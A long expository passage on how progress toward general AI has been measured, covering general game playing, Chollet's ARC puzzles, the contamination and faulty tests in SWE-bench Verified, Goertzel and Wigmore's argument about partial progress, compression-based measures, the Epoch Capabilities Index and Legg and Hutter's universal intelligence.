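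One rule of tic-tac-toe is that a player may mark a blank cell on their turn. The organisers often altered familiar games, for instance by wrapping a draughts board around a cylinder or using nine tic-tac-toe boards at once.

The first programs relied on rules of thumb that apply to many games, such as preferring positions that give you many legal moves or your opponent few. Cluneplayer, the winner in 2005, used the study period to play practice games and work out how much weight each rule deserved in the game at hand. This modest form of learning could go badly wrong. In the final game of the 2006 contest, a version of draughts in which captures were compulsory, Cluneplayer gave great weight to limiting its opponent's moves, and the best way it could find to do this was to sacrifice its own pieces.

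CadiaPlayer, which won in 2007, 2008 and 2012, used Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays out many quick games from the current position, choosing moves partly at random, and records the results. If one move leads to 60 wins in 100 trial games and another to 45, it ranks the first higher and explores it further. This requires no understanding of strategy in the ordinary sense, because the program only has to apply the rules quickly and keep count. By 2013 almost every program in the field used some version of this search. In later years the competition winner also played a demonstration match against a person. The programs lost the first of these matches and won all the others.

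The competition succeeded in that a single program could play many games its developers had never seen. Keeping the games secret prevented developers from specialising in one game, but they knew what kind of game to expect and specialised in that class instead. Every game was finite, the players could see the whole position, and the rules were complete and exact. Monte Carlo tree search depends on those conditions, because a program cannot play out thousands of trial games without knowing what each move will do. Machines seldom receive such a complete description of their situation outside a games contest, and Genesereth and Björnsson acknowledged that the technology had not yet found widespread application elsewhere.

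The competition also makes it harder to blame the lack of shared tests in AGI research on programs built for a specific test. Anyone who objected to fixed tasks could have entered a contest without them, yet none of the winners up to 2012 was among the thirteen projects on Wang's 2007 list. Johnston mentioned general game playing on the mailing list, but called it a weak example from an AGI perspective because the games were purely symbolic. Researchers building robots or modelling the brain had the same reason to avoid it as any other test that didn't measure progress toward their goals.

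### Chollet's measure of learning

By 2019 developers had found that they could also get a high score without general intelligence by giving a program an enormous amount of practice instead of writing the solution into it. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

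Chollet argued that developers can "buy" skill with either prior knowledge or training data, so a measure of intelligence has to take account of both. In simplified form, his measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the information it gains from practice. Generalisation difficulty reflects how far the test goes beyond what the system and its developers could have prepared for. The full version also gives more weight to tasks that people consider valuable.

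Suppose two systems each start with 10 units of prior knowledge and reach a skill of 80 on the same task, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 190. The first system's skill is divided by 20 and the second's by 200, so the first scores ten times as high. A program whose developers have already solved the task scores close to zero however skilled it is, because the task has almost no generalisation difficulty for it. Sanghi's program and Deep Blue would therefore both score badly.

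Chollet's measure precisely answers the argument from test-specific programs, but nobody can simply calculate it. He defined its terms using the mathematics of program length, which the C-Test also uses, and admitted that measuring all of a system's prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommended comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge and stating openly what that knowledge is.

His puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), put this into practice. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair results from applying some rule to the first, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or picking out the most common shape. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has at most three attempts to produce the second exactly. The puzzles require no language or school knowledge. Chollet intended them to rely only on assumptions people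 seem to be born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

Chollet made 1,000 puzzles for ARC, mostly by hand, and kept 200 of them private. He didn't generate them all with a program because a developer who worked out how the program operated could solve every puzzle it produced. He acknowledged that he had not shown that success at ARC predicted success at anything else, that many puzzles might share the same ideas, and that someone might still find an unintelligent shortcut. He compared his hopes for ARC with Newell's mistaken hopes for chess.

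### What happened to ARC

ARC stayed hard for programs longer than most benchmarks did, and its organisers at the ARC Prize Foundation replaced it twice. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has the same format but harder puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the first version's private puzzles, and at least two ordinary members of the public solved each puzzle in the second. The 2025 contest used ARC-AGI-2 and set strict limits on computing power. It drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, and the best score was 24 percent.

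The third version, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), changes the task to games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs, so it partly measures Chollet's "experience." Genesereth and Björnsson had imagined a similar contest in 2013, in which programs would have to work out the rules for themselves.

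The first results were very low. The blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, reported 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a few weeks after those models came out in 2026. Selected scores from ARC Prize's *Results* show what followed:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
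| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 (OpenAI) | September 2 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | November 10 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

A high score on one version did not guarantee a high score on the next. GPT-5.6 solved over 90 percent of the puzzles in the first two versions and almost none in the third, although all three are supposed to test the ability to learn something new. In July 2026 it was therefore still difficult to infer an ability from a score. By September the leading model did well on all three.

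Part of the later jump depends on how the model was tested, because GPT-6 Astra scored much lower when it could carry forward only written notes than when it could keep its own reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that preserving the reasoning shows what a model can do with its maker's tools, while allowing only notes treats all companies' models alike. When Astra could keep its reasoning, it needed on average about half as many actions per level as the typical person, although ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines.

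Astra also writes software and solves mathematical problems, so it is not a program that can do only ARC. A specialised system called Tycho did reach 100 percent on the public games on July 29, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. It combined a language model with software for building and checking a model of each game. But developers can study the public games as long as they like. The foundation tested Astra on games that it does not publish, so memorised solutions cannot explain Astra's result.

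Hidden games do not show how efficiently Astra learns in Chollet's sense. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes during the test, but not what it learned in training, which for a large language model includes far more text than anyone could read. Chollet wrote in 2019 that researchers should not use such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes. By that rule, comparing Astra with people is unfair to the people. Secrecy served its purpose in ARC, but the limit on prior knowledge was mostly not enforced.

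The foundation does not regard the result as proof of AGI. It notes that the games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, and it is considering how to test open-ended innovation next. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo warned in 2012 that replacing each test once machines can pass it, as website owners do with CAPTCHAs, selects tasks that are hard for current machines. The ARC series partly fits this pattern, although each version has also tested an ability that the previous one left out.

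### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified shows what can happen when a test's problems are not kept secret. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before a programmer fixed it, then writes its own fix, which must pass a set of tests. OpenAI produced this version in 2024 after experienced engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems, and it became a standard way for companies to report progress. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped using the scores.

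One reason was that many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests, for instance, required a function with a particular name that was not in the description, so a correct fix under another name would fail.

The other reason was the one Johnston gave, that the problems and their solutions were public and companies train their models on public code. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of the original solutions or problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a problem's identification number alone. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to a later release of the software that contained the missing detail. OpenAI compared this with giving students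 the questions and answers before a test.

In 2003, someone had to write a program specifically to answer IQ questions. A modern model can become partly specialized for a test without anyone intending it, because the test is on the internet. The benchmark's size did not prevent this, since 500 problems are no harder to learn from than 50 when a model trains on a large share of the world's public code.

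A pass was also weaker evidence of programming ability than it seemed. Brand and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, described the problems as mostly simple bug fixes in familiar projects. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four people who maintain three of the projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the automatic tests, and they would have rejected many of them. ("PRs," or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code.)

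OpenAI first recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the problems were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The company now wants experienced developers to write new problems specifically for testing. It has also praised an evaluation in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. This protects the questions and catches bad solutions that an automatic test would pass, but it is expensive, and the score once again depends on judges' opinions.

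## Whether partial progress can be seen at all

Even a secret, well-written test would be of little use to AGI researchers if their unfinished systems scored almost nothing on it. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) suggested that unfinished general intelligences might normally score this low. They called the difficulty of measuring intermediate progress well known, and asked whether researchers had just not been clever enough to find the right test or whether something about general intelligence made partial progress hard to measure.

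Researchers thought the final goal was comparatively easy to recognise. A machine could pass the Turing test, or a robot could get through university under the same rules as any other student. Researchers disagreed about which goal was best, but broadly accepted that goals of this kind made sense. But nobody could say what a system 25 or 50 percent of the way to such a goal should be able to do.

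Many tests of partial progress toward AGI were proposed. In the "coffee test," a robot enters an unfamiliar American house, finds the coffee and the machine, and works out what the buttons do. Other tests ask a program to answer questions about a story or to learn an arbitrary video game. For each test, some researchers thought only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others thought a narrow program could. Goertzel and Wigmore saw no way to settle the disagreement except for many people to try hard over a long time.

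### Eight components out of ten

Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation starts from a hypothesis they called cognitive synergy, that human-level intelligence depends on several components helping one another. In OpenCog, the system they were building, these included several kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. In their example, a human-level system needs ten components. With eight it works very badly, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. They added that nobody had an actual list of ten, that another design might need seven, and that the same thing could happen in a system without separate parts.

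They gave no formula, but a simple one shows how this could come about. Suppose a task requires all ten components to work, and each works with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance of completing the task = p¹⁰

| How often each component works | How often the system completes the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

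A team that raised every component's success rate from 50 to 70 percent would have made considerable progress, but an outside judge would still see a system that failed 97 times in 100.

Progress would still be measurable if synergy were the only obstacle, because with enough trials the judge could tell that 2.8 percent is better than 0.1 percent. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore needed a stronger premise, which they called tricky cognitive synergy. It holds that for any given task, some program is both much simpler than any six of the ten components and much better at the task. In the example above, a narrow program that succeeds 40 percent of the time would beat the general system until each component worked more than 91 percent of the time. If this held for every task, narrow programs would outscore the general system for most of its development.

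The premise extends the worry about test-specific programs to every possible test. Goertzel and Wigmore believed it because a component has to be flexible to work with many others, which makes it more complicated and harder to build than one that works alone. They had noticed this in OpenCog, where fitting a process into the whole system tended to take more work than preparing a similar process to run alone. They concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry very much about producing impressive intermediate results, because a partial system, like two thirds of a human brain, might not be much use.

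### Loosemore on mechanism and behaviour

Richard Loosemore, who had earlier objected to defining intelligence in terms of goals, replied under the post that he had been making a related argument for some time. He pictured all possible mechanisms as points in one space and all possible behaviours as points in another. Developers hope that neighbouring mechanisms produce similar behaviour, because then they can improve a system by small adjustments. Loosemore expected that they would often be wrong. A slight improvement in behaviour might require an enormous change in mechanism, perhaps one that nobody could find. Developers would keep adjusting settings without making progress or knowing why.

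Goertzel agreed that such sensitivity existed, even inside most of OpenCog's modules, but he thought careful analysis could still produce a workable design, which developers would then tune. Loosemore preferred to stay as close as possible to the human mind. He argued that evolution had used trial and error to find a region where small changes in mechanism have small effects, and that AGI builders could take advantage of that.

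If Loosemore was right, a bad design could produce good early results, so a rising score could mislead people as badly as a low one. *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, a set of mailing-list messages, describes a system that starts with a few well-structured pieces of knowledge from its programmers and works well for a while, "until it gradually seizes up." Loosemore compared its builders to someone laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface, where everything seems to fit as long as the area is small. Goertzel and Wigmore had the opposite worry, that people would give up on a good design because of its poor results.

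As a partial remedy, he proposed asking how a system had acquired its skills. A robot that made coffee would interest him only if it could show a history of learning, up to and including how to make coffee. Goertzel pointed out that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the robot reveal it step by step, as if it were learning.

### An excuse for having no results

Any project with nothing to show could use Goertzel and Wigmore's argument as an excuse. A team with six of the ten components it needs and a team whose design will never work would have similarly poor results, and a funder who accepted the argument could not use their scores to tell them apart. The funder would have a reason not to reject either project, but no reason to support one.

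Goertzel and Wigmore anticipated the suspicion that they were trying to avoid testing their software, and denied it. They wrote that they would love a rigorous way to measure intermediate progress, both to convince sceptics and funders and for their own benefit, and that if anyone found a compelling measure, "we will celebrate the occasion." Goertzel's other work supports this, because he co-wrote Adams and colleagues' 2012 roadmap, which looked for a practical way to measure progress towards human-level AGI. However, their sincerity doesn't show that their design would work.

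In the comments, Goertzel also narrowed the claim. He agreed that a team could measure its own progress if it trusted its approach. The OpenCog developers, for example, could check whether their components worked together as the theory required. The hard part was finding a measure, based purely on what a system accomplished, that people who doubted the theory would also accept. On this account, without a theory-neutral test, only people who accepted a team's theory could see its progress.

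The argument is also a conjecture. The paper says "We haven't proved anything here" and offers little evidence beyond experience with OpenCog. The premise about "any given task" is very strong, since one task on which a half-built general system beat every simpler program would refute it.

One reader, Tom Michael, worked in neuropsychological assessment, and his comment contains evidence on both sides. Damage to any of several brain areas can impair working memory, which suggests that those areas have to work together. Yet psychologists can measure a brain-injured person's difficulty with planning quite reliably, so a general intelligence with a damaged part can still get a meaningful score. They often cannot tell which underlying process the injury has affected. Michael wrote that simpler tasks would help to isolate it, but that narrow AI is likely to do best on those tasks. A system under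 construction may also behave differently from an injured adult brain, which was complete before the damage.

An anonymous reader suggested that the argument might apply to OpenCog but not to other approaches. The reader said that the builders of a general problem-solving method could test it on a series of narrow problems, without reprogramming it for each, and count how many it solved. Goertzel replied that a collection of specialised programs would score better on average until the general system was rather advanced. He saw more promise in testing programs on a wide variety of unannounced tasks. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on such a test until they reached a critical level of completeness, and would then make a large jump followed by steady progress.

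AIXI is a single mathematical definition, and NARS is built around one system of reasoning. Neither depended on combining separately built components, so synergy does little to explain why their developers shared no test with anyone else in the mid-2000s.

### The Hutter Prize as a test case

The first reader to comment, Josh Jordan, asked why the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress text from Wikipedia, was not a measure of progress that nobody could game. Goertzel answered that contestants would get small gains by slightly improving the statistical models in existing compressors, which would do little for AGI. He thought a humanlike mind connected to a compressor would probably do extremely well, but he could not see how the contest would evaluate anything between these two extremes, and he suspected that intermediate progress "may not be feasible." He thought the Loebner Prize had the same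 defect. He admitted that he was relying on intuition and had no way to persuade someone whose intuition differed.

Results within the contest have largely supported his view. The task has grown to compressing a gigabyte of Wikipedia, with limits on computing. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the leading entry is a version of CMIX, which combines many neural networks to predict the text one bit at a time. CMIX is a specialised compression program, and its success is not evidence of much beyond its ability to compress.

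This is partly because the rules count the size of the decompression program towards the total. Large language models are the systems that have gained the most general ability from predicting text, but they are too big to win, however well they predict. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, which is 14 times the size of the text it would have to compress.

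### Better prediction and general ability

Developers train language models to predict the next piece of a text, and they can measure each improvement. A better predictor is also a better compressor, not counting the size of the predictor itself. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that methods based on such models compress Wikipedia text to 0.85 bits per byte, compared with 2.58 for gzip, a common compression program.

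Whether intermediate gains in prediction bring any general ability is a separate question. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 language models from different organisations. They measured how many bits per character each model needed for recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and tested the models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was −0.93, which is negative because fewer bits mean better prediction. A straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of about three percentage points.

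Prediction was also harder to game than some of the benchmarks. Three models in Alibaba's Qwen series scored higher in mathematics than expected from their compression. Huang and colleagues tested how familiar each model was with the benchmark questions and found signs that the Qwen models had been trained on some of them, so they left those models out of the calculation for mathematics. Researchers can guard against the same problem in a compression test by using text written after the models' training ended.

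The relationship is probably not linear everywhere. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tested programming models on more languages and more kinds of task, including explaining and repairing code. They found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of a model's score. On that curve, saving a given number of bits per character multiplies the score by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed number of points. They suggest the earlier study covered only a part of the curve that looks straight.

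Huang and colleagues included only well-trained models whose abilities had already appeared, because weaker ones gave noisy results. That leaves out the stage that worried Goertzel and Wigmore, in which a system can hardly do anything. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied models near that stage, with between 14 million and 600 million parameters. Models of this size do little better than chance on school mathematics problems, trivia and programming exercises. The researchers measured how many bits a model needed to record the correct answer, rather than counting correct answers.

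Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of one in a million and, after more training, one in a thousand. It will almost certainly fail the question both times, but its score in bits falls from about 20 to about 10. Qin and colleagues found that when they plotted this score against how well the models predicted ordinary text, the results followed a single curve, however the models had been trained. The same calculation would help with the ten components. As the reliability of each rises from 50 to 80 percent, the chance that all ten succeed climbs only from 0.1 to 10.7 percent, but the score in bits falls from 10 to 3.2.

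So a more sensitive measurement can detect progress that ordinary marking misses. This method works only if the system can give a probability for any possible answer. Language models do this automatically, but many AGI projects of the mid-2000s were robots or programs that reasoned in logic, which usually just act or give an answer.

Better prediction does not always bring better performance, either. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that the two are linked across a wide variety of tasks when models learn from the same collection of text, but that the curve relating them differs greatly from task to task and does not always rise steadily. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that larger models were consistently better at their training task, which used molecules written as strings of characters, but that the improvement did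 not always carry over to other tasks. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) points out that studies of compression test a model on its own, whereas people now often use models with tools and feedback that greatly extend what the models can do.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Other researchers measure progress by combining many benchmarks. The Epoch AI research group merges results from 41 of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. A single benchmark is useful for only a limited time, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near the maximum. The group gets round this with a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who sat different exams. As Epoch AI explains, the calculation estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. In the standard form of the method,

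expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Models that have taken both an easy and a hard benchmark link the two, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can have places on the same scale even if they share no useful test.

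These are some of the record scores in Epoch AI's data from September 2026, rounded to whole points:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. This faster, steady rise looks nothing like the long period of failure and sudden jump that Goertzel predicted. But the trend begins with GPT-4, which could already do many things, so an earlier jump remains possible.

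Single tests sometimes followed the pattern Goertzel predicted, as when OpenAI's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games jumped between GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the ECI score rose only four points between the same two models, from 162 to 166. Goertzel's prediction was about unfamiliar tasks and was roughly right for these games, but he was wrong to expect that no other measure would show the progress in the meantime.

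The index still does not answer Goertzel and Wigmore's original question. No point on it stands for human-level AGI, so nobody can use it to say that a system is halfway there. It also averages over differences between abilities. Lee gives Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. In November 2026, Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

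### Why OpenCog is a different case

Language models are a counterexample to the broad claim that a simpler program will beat an unfinished general system at any task. They compress text far better than gzip, a program that only compresses data, if their own size is not counted. They were also unfinished as general systems. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for long-term memory storage in *A Definition of AGI* but still did well in mathematics.

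But Goertzel and Wigmore were thinking of systems like OpenCog, in which people design the memories and learning processes separately and then have to make them work together. A language model is mostly one large network, and training adjusts all of it together. Its success shows that a system can become more general in measurable steps, but somebody would have to complete a system like OpenCog to find out whether that kind can too.

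No one in 2006 could have inferred much from a compression score either. The best compressors could only compress, so there were no other abilities to compare with their scores. Goertzel still described measures of partial progress as "controversial and problematic" in a survey of AGI research published in December 2014.

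## A formal measure: Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Researchers could see partial progress much more easily if they had a measure that gave every agent a number, from the simplest program to a superhuman machine. Universal intelligence was the most ambitious attempt to provide one. Legg and Hutter derived it from the theory of AIXI, Hutter's definition of an ideal agent. They published a sketch in 2005 and the full version in December 2007. They started from their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part mathematically.

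### From the definition to a formula

A tester first has to give the agent a goal. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) used reward, as people do when they train animals, because an environment can give reward for anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. They decided against building the goal into the agent, which would limit each agent to one goal, and against explaining it in words, which would exclude any agent without language, even one as intelligent as a dog.

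The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action from a fixed list, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the environment can send "cold" with a reward of 0, "warm" with a reward of 1, or "hot" with a reward of 0.3. Mathematically, an agent is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. An environment is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. What produces the actions doesn't matter, so the agent could be a program or a person pressing keys.

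How well an agent does in one environment depends on how long the tester waits. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 at every step with an explorer that averages 0.2 for 80 steps and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps, the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. After 1,000 steps, the quick agent has about 900 and the explorer has 936.

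Researchers usually settle such cases by discounting later rewards. If each step reduces the value of a reward by 5 percent, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected any fixed limit of this kind, because some task will always need more foresight. They required instead that the rewards in an environment never add up to more than 1. The value of an agent π in an environment μ is then the total reward it can expect:

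V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps.

Legg and Hutter took the "wide range of environments" to be every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. This includes games of chance, because a computer can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it cannot predict the result. There are infinitely many such environments, so a total score cannot weight them all equally.

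Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. On an IQ test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A formula with fourth powers also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but examiners would mark that answer wrong. When simple environments count for more, an agent that looks for simple explanations will do better on average.

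They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, and halved an environment's weight for each additional bit. An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted total of its values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent |
| μ | One environment |
| E | All computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
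| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program for the environment on the reference machine |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence (Υ is the Greek capital upsilon) |

### A worked example

Suppose there were only two environments, a maze whose shortest program has 3 bits and a card game whose shortest program has 5.

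| | Maze | Card game | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/32 | |
| Agent A's value | 1 | 0 | 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0 = 0.125 |
| Agent B's value | 0.5 | 1 | 1/8 × 0.5 + 1/32 × 1 = 0.09375 |

Agent A scores higher. On another reference machine, the shortest program for the maze might be 5 bits long and the one for the card game 3 bits. Agent A would then score 0.03125 and agent B 0.140625, so the order would reverse although neither agent had changed.

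The real sum runs over infinitely many environments, and no procedure can calculate K in general. Legg and Hutter therefore presented the formula as a definition and left building a test for later.

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could change the order of two agents. Any universal computer can imitate any other by using a translation program, which limits the effect: changing the machine changes K, the length of the shortest program, by no more than a fixed number of bits. That hardly matters for a string that takes a million bits to describe. In the example, however, a two-bit change in each K multiplies one environment's weight by four and divides the other's by four, and the environments with the shortest programs have most of the total weight.

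### How simple agents rank

Even without calculating Υ, it is sometimes possible to argue that one agent must score higher than another. Legg and Hutter did this for several simple agents:

- An agent that acts at random scores low, because it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern.
- Deep Blue also scores very low. Chess has a fairly long program and therefore little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else.
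- An agent that records which action has earned most after each observation scores higher than both, because many environments have at least that much structure.
- An agent that remembers its last two actions does better still. It can succeed, for example, in an environment that pays only when the agent alternates between "up" and "down."
- An agent that also looks two steps ahead can cope with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a little at once, whereas climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down, when it earns more than five times as much as it would have by resting twice. A short-sighted agent mostly stays at the bottom.

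AIXI has the highest possible score, but Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would score. They thought that the human brain, which is specialised for information from the human senses, might not score much higher than some learning programs. They acknowledged that theory usually cannot rank more complicated agents. Their arguments covered the bottom and the very top of the scale, while systems such as Soar and NARS were somewhere in between.

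### Objections and replies

When Legg and Hutter presented the measure at conferences, the two most common criticisms were that an equation obviously could not define intelligence, and that the equation was obviously right and everybody already knew it. One of the two authors chased a critic out of the conference centre to ask what was wrong with the equation, but nobody who made the first criticism could explain.

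The measure is objective in that no judge's opinion affects the score. It is much less theory-neutral, as some of the more specific objections show.

Some critics cared about how an agent works inside, and cited Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up its answers in a stored table. Legg and Hutter replied that they wanted a machine able to solve a huge range of problems, even if it was absurdly inefficient. They argued similarly that if understanding, consciousness or creativity affects performance, the score already reflects it, and if it does not, it is irrelevant to building powerful machines. Their position is consistent, but a researcher who wants to reproduce the workings of the mind has no reason to share it.

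Others wanted the definition to mention limited resources, as Pei Wang's does. Legg and Hutter considered that either unnecessary or wrong. If every real agent has limited resources, the definition need not say so. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that people would not consider a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Wang's practical concern remains, however, because the formula gives the same score to a program that answers in a second and to one that makes the same choices but takes a thousand years to make each one.

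The measure also assumes that a tester can express any goal as a reward. Legg and Hutter had the environment give the rewards because an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compared to a person taking drugs. This arrangement suits programs that learn from reward, but Cyc would have needed an additional learning system before the formula could usefully measure its intelligence.

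Legg and Hutter made a good case that a definition of intelligence can be useful even if nobody can calculate it. They compared the problem to defining randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a large number of statistical tests. If mathematicians instead defined a random sequence as one that passes those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argued that researchers should likewise define intelligence as well as they can and then look for better ways to approximate it.

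### Machines that favour one environment

Legg and Hutter also based the measure on computation so that it would favour no species or culture. But a biased choice of reference machine can bring favouritism back. Legg conceded in June 2007 that the machine was to some extent a free parameter of the definition. He suggested allowing only machines that reflect aspects of our universe, or measuring how much extra program code an environment needs given a store of world knowledge such as Wikipedia. In the full paper, he and Hutter wrote that they expected switching between simple machines to have only a minor effect on highly intelligent agents.

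A year later, Hibbard proved that an unrestricted choice could make the score depend almost entirely on any single environment. The proof constructs a reference machine with three rules:

1. The one-bit program "1" produces the favoured environment, which therefore has a weight of one half.
2. A program that begins with between one and n zeros, followed by a 1, produces nothing.
3. A program that begins with n + 1 zeros runs as it would on an ordinary machine.

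Every other environment now needs a program at least n + 1 bits longer than before. With n = 10, their combined weight is less than one thousandth. If the favoured environment is chess, Deep Blue scores about 0.5, almost the highest score possible on that machine, while an agent that excels at everything except chess scores almost nothing. Legg and Hutter used the same formula to show that Deep Blue had very little general intelligence.

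Hibbard studied a finite version of the measure in which environments with the same number of possible states have equal weight and never return to an earlier state. In that version all agents get the same score, because for every environment that rewards a given action at some point there is another that punishes it. Agents therefore cannot use an environment's past behaviour to predict its future. A useful measure has to favour environments in which agents can learn from experience, so its designers must choose which kinds of regularity to include.

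Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language that handles numbers, since numbers describe much of the physical world. He also proposed a minimum length for the programs, so that a few tiny environments could not dominate the score. These changes would make the measure more relevant to the real world but less universal.

Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved a stronger result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showing that a bad choice of reference machine can make even AIXI perform badly. The probabilities AIXI initially assigns to different environments depend on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter constructed a machine that makes AIXI assign a high probability to "hell," a reward of zero forever, if it departs from some arbitrary routine. As long as the routine earns a little reward, AIXI keeps to it and never gets evidence that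 departing from it would not lead to hell. For example, if the task is to predict a series of zeros and ones and the routine gets only every third digit right, AIXI will be right a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time.

They drew several conclusions for universal intelligence:

- An AIXI built on one machine can score almost as low as possible when the measure uses another.
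- For any given AIXI, there is a version of the measure on which it scores close to 0 while the best agent scores close to 1.
- Any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, comes close to the maximum on some version of the measure.

Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective." A program that only predicts does not have this problem. A forecaster who wrongly expects sun sees the rain and can correct the mistake, so a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of errors. But an agent that never tries an action does not find out what that action would have led to.

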